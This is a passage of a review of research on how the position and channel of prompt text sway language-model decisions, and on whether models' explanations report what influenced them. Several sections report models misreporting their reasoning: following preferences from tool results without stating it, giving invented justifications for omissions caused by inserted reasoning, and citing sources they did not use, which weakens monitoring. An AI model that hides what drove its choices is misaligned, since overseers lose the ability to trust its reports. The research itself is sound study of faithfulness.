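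But the two conditions used different wording. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that criticizes centrists to a socialist may be following that instruction. The experiment shows what such a system prompt can do, but it can't show that the same statement has more influence in one message than in the other.

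The same problem affects the second half of the study, in which the models ranked four cases by priority for a scarce resource. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the statement that the user was Black appeared in the user's message, and A, C, B, D when it appeared in the system prompt. One of the six pairs of cases is reversed, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the user's message did.

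The researchers also tried implying the identity through the user's tastes, habits and values. In most models this changed the rankings more than naming the identity did. A list of someone's values contains information that a label doesn't, so the larger effect may not be due to the identity being less explicit.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) separates the effects of position and channel much more cleanly. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost always got right, and added a note recommending a wrong answer. The same note appeared at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message or after the answer options. Comparing the first two placements tests the effect of channel, since both put the note just before the question, and comparing the last two tests the effect of position, since both are in the user's message.

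Position had a much larger effect than channel. A bare note such as "The answer is B" produced errors on 10.9% of questions when it was in the system message and 21.7% when it came after the options. A persuasive but false argument instead caused more errors when it came early, with 67.2% at the top of the user's message and 40.4% after the options. Changing only the channel changed the error rate by 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 points for the argument, with fewer errors in both cases when the text was in the system message.

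The reversal is hard to reconcile with a general rule about where to place information. Perhaps an argument works best before the question because it affects how the model reads the question, while a bare assertion influences the model only by being the last thing it read. Ni did not test an explanation, but the reversal also appeared with an independently written prompt.

The wording of the note also affected this model's errors more than placing the note in the system message did. Attributing the note to the session's organizer or a professor, instead of another participant, added about 10 points of error for the bare note and 25 for the argument. A confident tone, instead of a hesitant one, added 16 points for the bare note and 27 for the argument. The difference between attributing it to the organizer and to the professor was less than 2 points.

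Ni made a similar comparison with the model's own earlier answers, on questions that it got right only sometimes. A bare wrong note led the model to abandon 27.6% of its correct answers. Showing the model its earlier worked solution first reduced this effect by 22.3 percentage points when the solution appeared as the model's own previous turn, and by 22.2 points when the same text appeared in the user's message as another participant's work. Seeing the earlier solution also made the model less likely to correct its mistakes. A bare correct note fixed 80.2% of wrong answers without the earlier solution in view and 23.3% with it.

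These results come from a single model, and models differ widely in how readily they defer. Ni cites a comparison in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The channel may also affect instructions differently from facts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple writing rules, placing the same rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, two models complied better when the rules were in one place, two complied better when they were in the other, and one showed no effect. None showed a reliable benefit from headings and bullet points. By 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any format or position, so a designer with that many rules would probably gain more by deleting some than by moving or reformatting them.

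There is a hint that, on longer tasks, the channel with more influence on an agent's behaviour isn't always the more useful one. *SCOPE* (2025) gave an agent written guidelines for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps.

| Guidelines | Tasks solved | Errors along the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.73% | 1,714 |
| In the system prompt | 46.06% | 1,461 |
| In the user's message | 41.21% | 1,000 |
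| Split between the two | 35.76% | 1,204 |

Guidelines prevented more errors when placed in the user's message than in the system prompt, but the agent solved fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that it followed them too strictly and stopped exploring too early. The difference in errors is more striking than the difference in tasks solved. The percentages are consistent with a set of 165 questions, which would make the system prompt's lead only eight questions, and chance could easily explain a gap that small.

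### Asking a model what it finds important

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer et al., 2025) compared what models treat as important with what they rate as important. If the two matched, a designer could simply ask a model which parts of a prompt stand out to it. The researchers had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The information a model keeps in a ten-word summary is presumably what it treats as most important. The researchers then had models rate the importance of the same kinds of information on a five-point scale.

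The ratings matched the summaries poorly, with an average correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.56. This was partly because the ratings were unstable. When a model rated the same list again in a different order, its two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.45 on average.

The summaries were far more consistent, at 0.98, but a baseline that selected content at random scored 0.92 on the same measure. A stricter comparison of which individual claims a model included each time provides better evidence. Agreement there was about 0.75 to 0.80, where 0 means no better than chance. So the models had fairly stable priorities, but they couldn't report them reliably.

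These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones gave more accurate ratings, so the gap may have narrowed since. A fact's importance in a summary also isn't the same as its influence on a decision. Still, an agent's statement that a spending limit is crucial is weak evidence that the limit affects its purchases.

### Making a fact available or implying that it counts

Prominence could change a decision in two ways. It could make a fact available, so that the model finds it, or no longer has to work it out, when it chooses. It could also imply that the fact should affect the decision, as when someone repeats a warning that everybody has already heard.

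Availability best explains the gain from stating outright that a source was honest. The models had trouble inferring this from the check, and the statement meant they didn't have to. Moving a fact out of a weak position in a long prompt should help for the same reason. In such cases, results on a recall probe should improve along with the decision.

In the restatement experiment, repeating a fact seems to have helped more by implying that the fact was relevant than by improving recall. Qwen3.5-27B could already identify the more reliable source about 99% of the time before the restatement, so recall had almost no room to improve. The rule is the clearest case, since it added 39.2 points despite containing no information about the scenario. The evidence for restatement is not decisive, however, because a model could pass the recall probe and still fail to use the fact unprompted. Placing a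 copy next to the decision might fix that without implying relevance.

To separate the two, an experimenter could repeat a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the binder in the cabinet scenarios, and swap its value. If the colour started to influence the choice, repetition alone would be enough to make the model treat a fact as relevant. The experimenter could also give the model a mundane reason for the repetition, such as software that prints every notice twice, and see whether the effect shrinks.

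If an agent can't report its spending limit, moving or repeating the limit is a sensible remedy. If it reports the limit correctly but still overspends, the designer should probably tell it what the limit requires. Researchers who simulate people have less freedom to make such changes. If they tell a fishing agent to consider the fish stock before choosing its catch, and it then catches less when fish are scarce, they have mostly measured whether it follows instructions. Repeating the notice about the stock without comment also steers the agent, but more subtly.

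## What an agent's explanation reveals about the facts it used

Outside experiments, agents make most decisions only once. Nobody repeats a purchase with a different fact in the prompt to see whether the agent would buy something else, so the agent's explanation is often the only evidence of what influenced it. Explanations contain useful information about these influences, but they omit some and exaggerate others. Whether an explanation mentions a fact can also depend on where the fact was in the prompt.

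### What a citation claims

Suppose a fishing agent is given a notice that fish are scarce, and it catches 5 tons. It might write "The notice says fish are scarce", which mentions the notice, or "I am catching 5 tons because fish are scarce", which gives the scarcity as the reason for the catch. Neither sentence shows that the notice changed the catch.

The same gap exists in citations. Khan and Bhuyan found models citing passages they had not used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document causally influenced the statement. Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. These agents cited unused sources about as often as the model they were built from, and one did so slightly more often.

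A single explanation is also weak evidence because a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs on the same prompt, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out.

### The same preference in a message or a tool result

Gema and colleagues found that all 15 of their models were less likely to say in their reasoning that they were tailoring an answer to a user's preference when the preference came from a tool result rather than the user's message. In one scenario, a user in Ohio asks which arguments to raise at a county meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. The prompt also reveals the user's politics, either in a summary that states them or in raw material from which the model has to infer them, such as old messages about wanting to volunteer with refugees. The wording is identical whether this text appears in the user's message or in a tool result.

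Their main measure is the verbalized commitment rate:

verbalized commitment rate = answers that follow the preference and whose reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer to it / all answers that follow the preference

Just mentioning the user's politics doesn't count. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also had a higher rate when the preference was stated rather than implied. This was partly because stated preferences were clearer, but in the 11 models that rated the clarity of each text, an estimated gap of 13 to 14 points remained between stated and implied preferences that were equally clear.

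The rate leaves out answers that did not follow the preference, so a model can't lower it just by ignoring tool results. Suppose 60 of 100 answers follow a preference in the user's message and the model says so in 45 of them, a rate of 75%. If 50 of 100 follow the same preference in a tool result and the model says so in 20, the rate is 40%. The rate is lower because placement changed how often the model reported following the preference when it did so, not because fewer answers followed it. In the actual study, averaged over all models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference in each of the four conditions.

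However, this comparison has a weakness, because the answers that follow the preference may come from different scenarios in each placement. If the model follows a preference in the user's message even in harder scenarios, the two groups differ in more than placement. An answer can also agree with a preference without being changed by it. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position when the prompt contained no preference. Each scenario also came in two versions with opposite preferences, so comparing the answers to the two versions would give a proper swap test.

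A low verbalized commitment rate matters less if the model rarely follows the preference anyway, which was the case for the OLMo models with tool results. The gpt-oss models followed preferences often and seldom said so. To capture this difference, Gema and colleagues calculated the share of all answers that followed the preference without stating a decision to do so:

unverbalized adoption rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

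In all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. In the refugee scenario, for example, gpt-oss-120b read the old messages in a tool result and wrote a one-sided case for accepting the refugees. In its reasoning, it described the task as giving balanced talking points and never mentioned the user's views.

Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how each source shaped the answer had mixed results. It narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because reporting got worse for user messages.

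The cause of the gap is unclear. Models may treat tool results differently, or they may have learned to write phrases like "the user prefers" about what users say. The language model that judged the reasoning may also recognize such phrases more easily. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same main pattern.

An agent's reasoning may therefore be least informative to overseers about facts the agent looked up for itself. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect which answers had followed a preference. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer helped slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable improvement when the preference was in a tool result.

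### When the stated reason differs from the inferred one

Another way to check a model's explanations is to infer from its choices which information affects them, then compare the result with its explanations. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software packages and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on all four.

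For each model and type of decision, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices:

log odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight of attribute × A's advantage on attribute)

A's advantage on an attribute is the number of levels by which it beats B, from −2 to 2. The inferred driver is the attribute whose term in the sum most supports the chosen option. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1.0. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2.0. Safety is then the driver of this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight. A model that names efficacy as its reason describes its general priorities fairly but misidentifies the driver of this choice.

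The regression predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute that the model named was the one inferred to have driven its choice.

The regression could have been wrong in the remaining cases, so the researchers tested it by editing the prompts. They used three combinations of model and decision (GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software), all without extended reasoning, and kept only the 314 cases in which the stated and inferred drivers differed.

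| Choices that changed, out of 314 | Inferred driver edited | Stated driver edited |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed from the prompt | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to "medium" for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the explanation and the regression disagreed, the regression better predicted what would change the choice. But these cases were selected for disagreement, so the figures don't describe explanations in general. Some of the changes in choice are also ordinary variation. When Freedman and Toni reordered the same problems and sampled new answers without changing any attribute, two answers to one problem agreed only 73.3% of the time. This makes the 36.0% for the stated driver hard to interpret, although the difference between the columns is still informative.

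Many of the mismatches were also close calls, in which two attributes contributed almost equally and naming either would be reasonable. In the quarter of cases where the top attribute had the smallest lead, the models named a different one 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where it had the largest lead.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) made a similar comparison using 35,223 stated reasons for hotel choices. For each model, it ranked the hotels' attributes twice, once by how often they appeared in the reasons and once by how much they affected the choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, so the attributes that models mentioned most often were broadly the ones that most affected their choices.

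The exceptions are more relevant to placement. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on choices but appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons. A reader relying on these explanations would have overestimated how much brand mattered and almost certainly missed the effect of list order.

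### Supplying a fact that the model said was missing

Some explanations are easy to test. If a model says it rejected a candidate because the profile lacks a date of death, an experimenter can add one and ask again. Rastogi, cited earlier for finding that models often say facts are missing when they are present, ran this test on small open models.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was given six short profiles and asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original choice. It also kept that choice when he added either sentence to the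 profile of a third film, which it hadn't mentioned. The added date was false, but it supplied the information the model had said was missing.

The table counts the cases in which one of the two sentences moved the model to the rejected option and the other did not.

| Models and number of options | Cases compared | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence did |
|---|---|---|---|
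| Three models, four options | About 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | About 310 | 10 | 6 |
| The first three models, six options | About 550 | 32 | 15 |

In the first row, the odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, and the result remained significant after Rastogi corrected for 12 comparisons. The effects in the other two rows are in the same direction but weren't significant after the correction. The small number of switches may explain why the result didn't replicate with other models.

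Even in the first row, adding the missing fact produced only 18 more switches than adding the irrelevant sentence, about 5% of cases. Addressing the stated reason therefore changed some decisions but left most unchanged. This doesn't prove that the other explanations were false, because a candidate can have several faults, and fixing one may not be enough to make it win.

Apart from the difference in relevance, the sentence with the missing fact usually read more naturally than the other sentence and named another candidate more often. In the third of cases where the two sentences were most similar in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant.

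The result with the strongest statistical support was unrelated to the model's stated reason. With six options, there were 36 cases where an irrelevant sentence changed the choice when added to the rejected option's profile but not when added to that of an unmentioned third option. The reverse happened in 9 cases. The rejected option was probably the runner-up, so a small change to its profile was more likely to alter the choice. Oddly, a separate measure of the probability the model gave each option suggested the opposite. An experimenter who adds a fact to the runner-up's profile without testing a control sentence could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the model's explanation was accurate.

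Rastogi also shows that scoring errors can change such counts. In 17.1% of the responses he could check, an early version of his scoring program recorded the option that the model had just rejected as its choice. With that error, six of the 12 comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

### Text inserted into a model's reasoning

An agent can explain a decision while making it or afterwards, and the two accounts can differ. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, using 50 questions whose answers almost always included one particular item. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, for a reason that was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's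 name) or extreme (hatred of humans). Afterwards, they asked the model why it had omitted the item.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item listed, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Inserted reason acknowledged, plausible | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
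| Inserted reason acknowledged, extreme | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

Across 45,000 lists, the inserted text clearly changed the models' answers, much as a misleading hint did in the reasoning of R1-Llama-8B. But when asked to explain the omission, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

Several details of the method lower the rates of acknowledgement. A response counted only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. In the conversations printed in the paper, the system prompt describes the reasoning as private to the model, which could discourage a model from discussing it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the follow-up question after every list or only when the item was missing. If they asked it every time, some models had no omission to explain. The rates also may not apply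 to an ordinary notice about fish stocks, because an order to omit Einstein isn't a fact about the task.

The paper also informally compares different placements of an instruction to omit Lincoln from a list of American presidents. When the instruction was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 explained that the user had asked for the omission. When the same text was in the system prompt or the model's reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 still left Lincoln out but gave a historical justification. This is only one example, but it fits the finding of Gema and colleagues that models report an influence most readily when it comes from the user's message.

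### Evidence that explanations are informative

Tests that plant a misleading cue and look for silence can find only failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once with the explanation and once without:

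normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its own decision contains information an outsider could not simply guess.

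Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the men died in both versions.

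Models also rarely cite facts that are obviously irrelevant. Freedman and Toni replaced one of the four drug attributes with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these as the most important attribute in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified them as the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%, so the models were largely right not to mention them. This is good evidence that models don't pick reasons at random, but weaker evidence of whether they would report an irrelevant fact that did influence them, as list position did in the hotel choices.

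Further support comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of options, such as two condominiums, when choosing between them. It used 5,000 choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models to report those weights. The paper concluded that models can describe such internal processes in quantitative detail.

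### Which facts to test

Testing the facts that an explanation names can show that it overstates a fact's importance, but can't reveal an influence that it leaves out. For example, someone who tested only the stated reasons for the hotel choices would have missed the effect of the list's order.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, recommend reserving part of any testing budget for facts chosen without regard to the explanation. In their own tests, five models answered questions and rated the influence of each part of the input from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each part several times and recorded how often the answer changed. Their score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the rating and this frequency:

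| Type of question | Score |
|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.965 |
| Combining facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA) | 0.783 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.709 |
| Yes-or-no questions with implicit steps (StrategyQA) | 0.458 |

These scores look better than they are. A model that rated every part 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5, so it would score at least 0.75 even if its ratings had nothing to do with its decisions. The ratings for the last two types were worse than rating every part 0.5. Those for mathematics were excellent, probably because changing a number in a calculation obviously changes the result.

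Asking an agent to cite the facts it used can also affect its decision. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced anchoring on all five test questions, although the effect fell just short of significance. Agents made to list the facts they considered may therefore behave slightly differently from the agent that will be deployed. It is safer to use the explanations the agent normally writes, or to ask for one after it has acted.

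Little is known about whether a fact has more influence in the runs where the agent mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared whether about 30 pieces of reasoning acknowledged a cue from an authority with a measure of how strongly the cue had affected the model internally. The correlation was almost exactly zero. The paper calls this result inconclusive because the sample was small and not chosen at random.

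### What a citation rate can support

A citation rate is enough to answer questions about what agents write. A citation can also show that an agent read a fact, if the citation is correct and too specific to be a guess. For example, an agent that writes "the lake holds 38 tons" almost certainly found that number in its prompt. Claims about what changed the agent's action require a swap or removal test.

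| Claim about the fishery | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Agents mention the notice more often when it comes last | Citation rates for both positions, scored in the same way |
| Agents say that the notice decided their catch | Citation rate that counts only statements of this kind |
| The notice changes the catch | Swap test |
| The notice changes the catch more when it comes last | Swap test at both positions |
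| The agent's reasons leave out something important | Swap or removal tests of facts that it did not mention |

Comparing agents that cited the notice with agents that didn't takes fewer runs than a swap test, but it can give a wrong estimate of the notice's effect. Suppose agents that cited a "scarce" notice caught 5 tons on average and the others caught 12. The notice may not have caused the 7-ton difference, because something else could have caused both the citation and the small catch. For example, a cautious agent may be more likely to discuss the stock and would have caught little anyway. A swap test avoids this problem because it counts every run, including those that never mention the notice.

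## Simulated purchases and choices with highlighted information

Shopping and prize games are convenient tests of prominence, because an experimenter can change how an option is presented and count how often agents pick it. A change in presentation that leaves the options themselves the same, such as ticking one box on a website in advance, is called a nudge. Agents have usually followed nudges more than people do. It is hard to say when this is a fault, because many nudges also contain information that a sensible buyer would use.

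### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, used a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes, shown in a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table shows what each type of prize is worth but hides how many each basket holds. Before choosing, the player can open cells to see these numbers, usually for 2 points each.

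An earlier version of the study, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, prints an example in which prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. The player opens three cells and takes a basket with five A prizes and four B prizes:

net payoff = (5 × 23) + (4 × 7) − (3 × 2) = 143 − 6 = 137 points

The prize values always add up to 30, and a cell holds five prizes on average, so a basket picked blindly earns about 150 points. The player in the example spent points on information and still scored less than that. The best possible strategy is to open a few informative cells and then stop, which earns about 184 points a game.

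The fourteen models tested ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2025. Each played roughly 300 to 340 games per type of nudge under each prompting method. The researchers compared the models' choices with records of people playing matching games.

### Defaults, suggestions, highlights and free cells

The first nudge was a default. Before opening any cells, the player could accept the basket with the most prizes in total. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people.

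Taking every default was a good policy in this game. In the earlier version of the study, the four models that did so each earned 179.5 points per game, compared with 174.9 for people, though chance could explain that difference. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned only 143.

But the basket with the most prizes isn't always worth the most points. Suppose prize A is worth 29 points and prize B is worth 1. A default basket with four As and ten Bs is worth 126 points, while a basket with seven As and five Bs is worth 208. Players can see the prize values for free, so they can tell when the default is a poor choice. People made little use of this information, since they accepted good and bad defaults about equally often.

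A default could still influence a model that refused it. Gemini 1.5 Pro never accepted the default at the start unless the prompt included examples of human play, yet it ended up with the default basket about 90% of the time.

The second nudge suggested a basket and opened that basket's fullest cell for free, either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice. The suggested basket was random, but the instructions did not mention this. People took 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. Many models took more, and in the earlier version Claude 3 Haiku took 99% of the early ones. Timing strongly affected others. o3 Mini, for example, took early suggestions more often than people did but took only 7% of late ones. Some decline is reasonable, because the player may have found a good basket by the time a late suggestion arrives.

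A player who accepts every random suggestion does no better than one who picks blindly. But the free cell can make a basket attractive. For example, eight A prizes worth 19 points each total 152 points before counting the B prizes. People earned 171 to 174 points with suggestions, about the same as without them, while most models earned 137 to 166.

The third nudge, highlighting, put one random row on sale, so that opening each of its cells cost 1 point instead of 3. When the sale row held the most valuable prize, people opened their first cell there 94% of the time. When it didn't, people still started there 57% of the time, and eight of the models did so between 83% and 100% of the time. Cherep and colleagues treat starting there in the second case as following a poor cue. Some of these choices may be sensible, however, because the sale makes the row's information cheaper as well as more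 prominent. For example, a row worth 12 points at 1 point per cell can easily be a better choice than a row worth 13 points at 3 points per cell.

The last nudge opened six cells for free. Three were always random. Depending on the version, the other three were also random, had unusually high or low counts, or were calculated to help a human player most. Across these versions, in that order, people's average earnings rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini's stayed between 130 and 138. All three versions opened the same number of cells, so the rise in GPT-5's earnings is good evidence that it responded to the value of the information.

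Models also searched in odd ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without opening anything, while GPT-4o Mini often spent points to open whole rows or columns. Yet with a default available, nearly all the models earned about as many points as people did, so an evaluation that recorded only points would have missed these differences.

### Reasoning, human examples and newer models

Asking the models to reason step by step changed little. Adding 12 games played by people to the prompt made some models search more like people. GPT-4o's distance from people in the default games fell from over 0.7 to 0.34 or less, on a scale where 0 means that two groups open the same numbers of cells equally often and 1 means that they never overlap. The examples did not remove the models' extra sensitivity to nudges.

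Letting thinking models think for longer had a larger effect. At its minimal setting, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time and early suggestions 64% of the time. Both rates fell as its thinking increased, and at the medium setting it took the default less often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, followed misleading highlights more often at its medium setting than at its low one. More thinking also raised GPT-5's cost in the default games, to nearly 30 times the minimal setting's cost at the low setting and over 100 times at medium.

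*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 3,600 agents used a web browser to buy groceries from a simulated shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product, labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction, or did neither.

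Half the agents saw the cue on one product and half saw it on the other, so the results give a swap effect. If agents choose the marked product a share p of the time:

swap effect = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time, a swap effect of 84 points. High reasoning lowered the rate to 86% and the swap effect to 72 points. But it made agents slightly more likely to choose the product with the satisfaction label, raising that rate from 96% to 98% and the swap effect from 92 to 96 points. Models differed widely around these averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is close to chance.

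Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which cues an agent is susceptible to but does not remove the susceptibility. Unlike a preselected box, however, a satisfaction label gives information about the milk, if the label is true. An agent asked only for its "preferred product" has little else on which to base its choice. Agents were also told to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have made them reluctant to change the shop's selection.

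### Price, ratings and sales messages in a web shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, software that intercepts each web page and rewrites it before an agent reads it. In OneStopMarket, a realistic test shop, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in its cart. To nudge the agent, they added a line below one product's title, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site.

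The researchers ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. In the original pairs, the products' ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and their prices by at most 50%. Later trials used pairs with equal ratings, then pairs with equal ratings and prices. The table shows how much the chance of choosing a product changed, in percentage points.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Nudge | Nudge, ratings and prices equal |
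|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

Many of the models seem to use a series of tie-breakers. GPT-5 mostly followed the rating, then price if ratings were equal, then the nudge if prices were equal too. As a result, the effect of the same sales line on GPT-5 ranged from 13 to 53 points, depending on how else the products differed. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored nearly everything except order, and a product's chance of being chosen rose by 88.8 points when the model viewed it first. Most other models leaned towards the second product when ratings were equal. Option order therefore affects models' purchases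 as well as their answers to exam questions.

The human figures come from 30 recruits who made 50 choices each, and only the nudge had a statistically significant effect on what they chose. People may have differed from the agents partly because they have tastes. Someone who dislikes the look of a lamp won't buy it for a slightly better rating, while an agent that knows nothing about its user can judge only by what is on the page. Some of the ten lines were also real reasons to choose or avoid a product. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, and a ban on returns is a drawback.

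Six of the models also received a sentence describing the user's view of expert recommendations. The recommendations lost almost all their influence if the user did not trust them. If the user valued them highly, the models followed them nearly every time and largely disregarded price and rating. So these agents could discount promotional text when given a reason to, but otherwise tended to accept it.

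### Treats and practical purchases

A prompt can also favour one option without mentioning it. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, in about 140,000 trials. A sentence before the question made the purchase sound either pleasurable or practical, for example by describing it as a treat after a small reward or as an ordinary purchase with no special reason.

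On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often after a pleasurable cue as after a practical one. The treat raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised them by 36%. Letting the four Qwen models reason first did not reduce the effect, and it increased the effect in two of them.

According to the theory of human choice that the researchers were testing, such cues change how much a buyer cares about quality and price:

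value = (quality weight × quality) − (price weight × price)

Suppose a plain jam has a quality score of 60 and costs $5, and a fancy one has a score of 80 and costs $8. With a quality weight of 0.1 and a price weight of 1, the plain jam has a value of 6 − 5 = 1 and the fancy one has a value of 8 − 8 = 0. If a pleasurable cue doubles the quality weight, the values become 7 and 8, and the buyer switches to the fancy jam.

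To test whether the cues changed the weight the models gave to price and quality in this way, Sun and colleagues varied the premium product's price and quality in small steps for the ten models whose output probabilities they could read. The pleasurable version made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. The cues shifted the models' choices in the same direction as people's, but mostly not through the mechanism the theory proposes. No human participants answered the same questions, so the study compares the models with a theory and earlier experiments.

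Sun and colleagues raise the possibility that the models simply treated the cue as information about the user. Someone who calls a purchase a treat has arguably asked for something nicer. A gift card reveals less about what the buyer wants, which would fit its smaller effect. The cues also influenced choices most when a model had no strong preference between the products, much like the nudges in ABxLab.

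### Information shown and information sought

In these shops, the cue was already on the page, but agents often have to decide what to look up. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let models choose what to read before making a risky decision.

In one scenario, a disease threatens 600 people. The safe option saves 200 of them for certain, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Another version states the same outcomes as deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the safe option. Before deciding, a model could request up to two, three or four of seven information cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". In a further condition there were no cards. The wording gap is:

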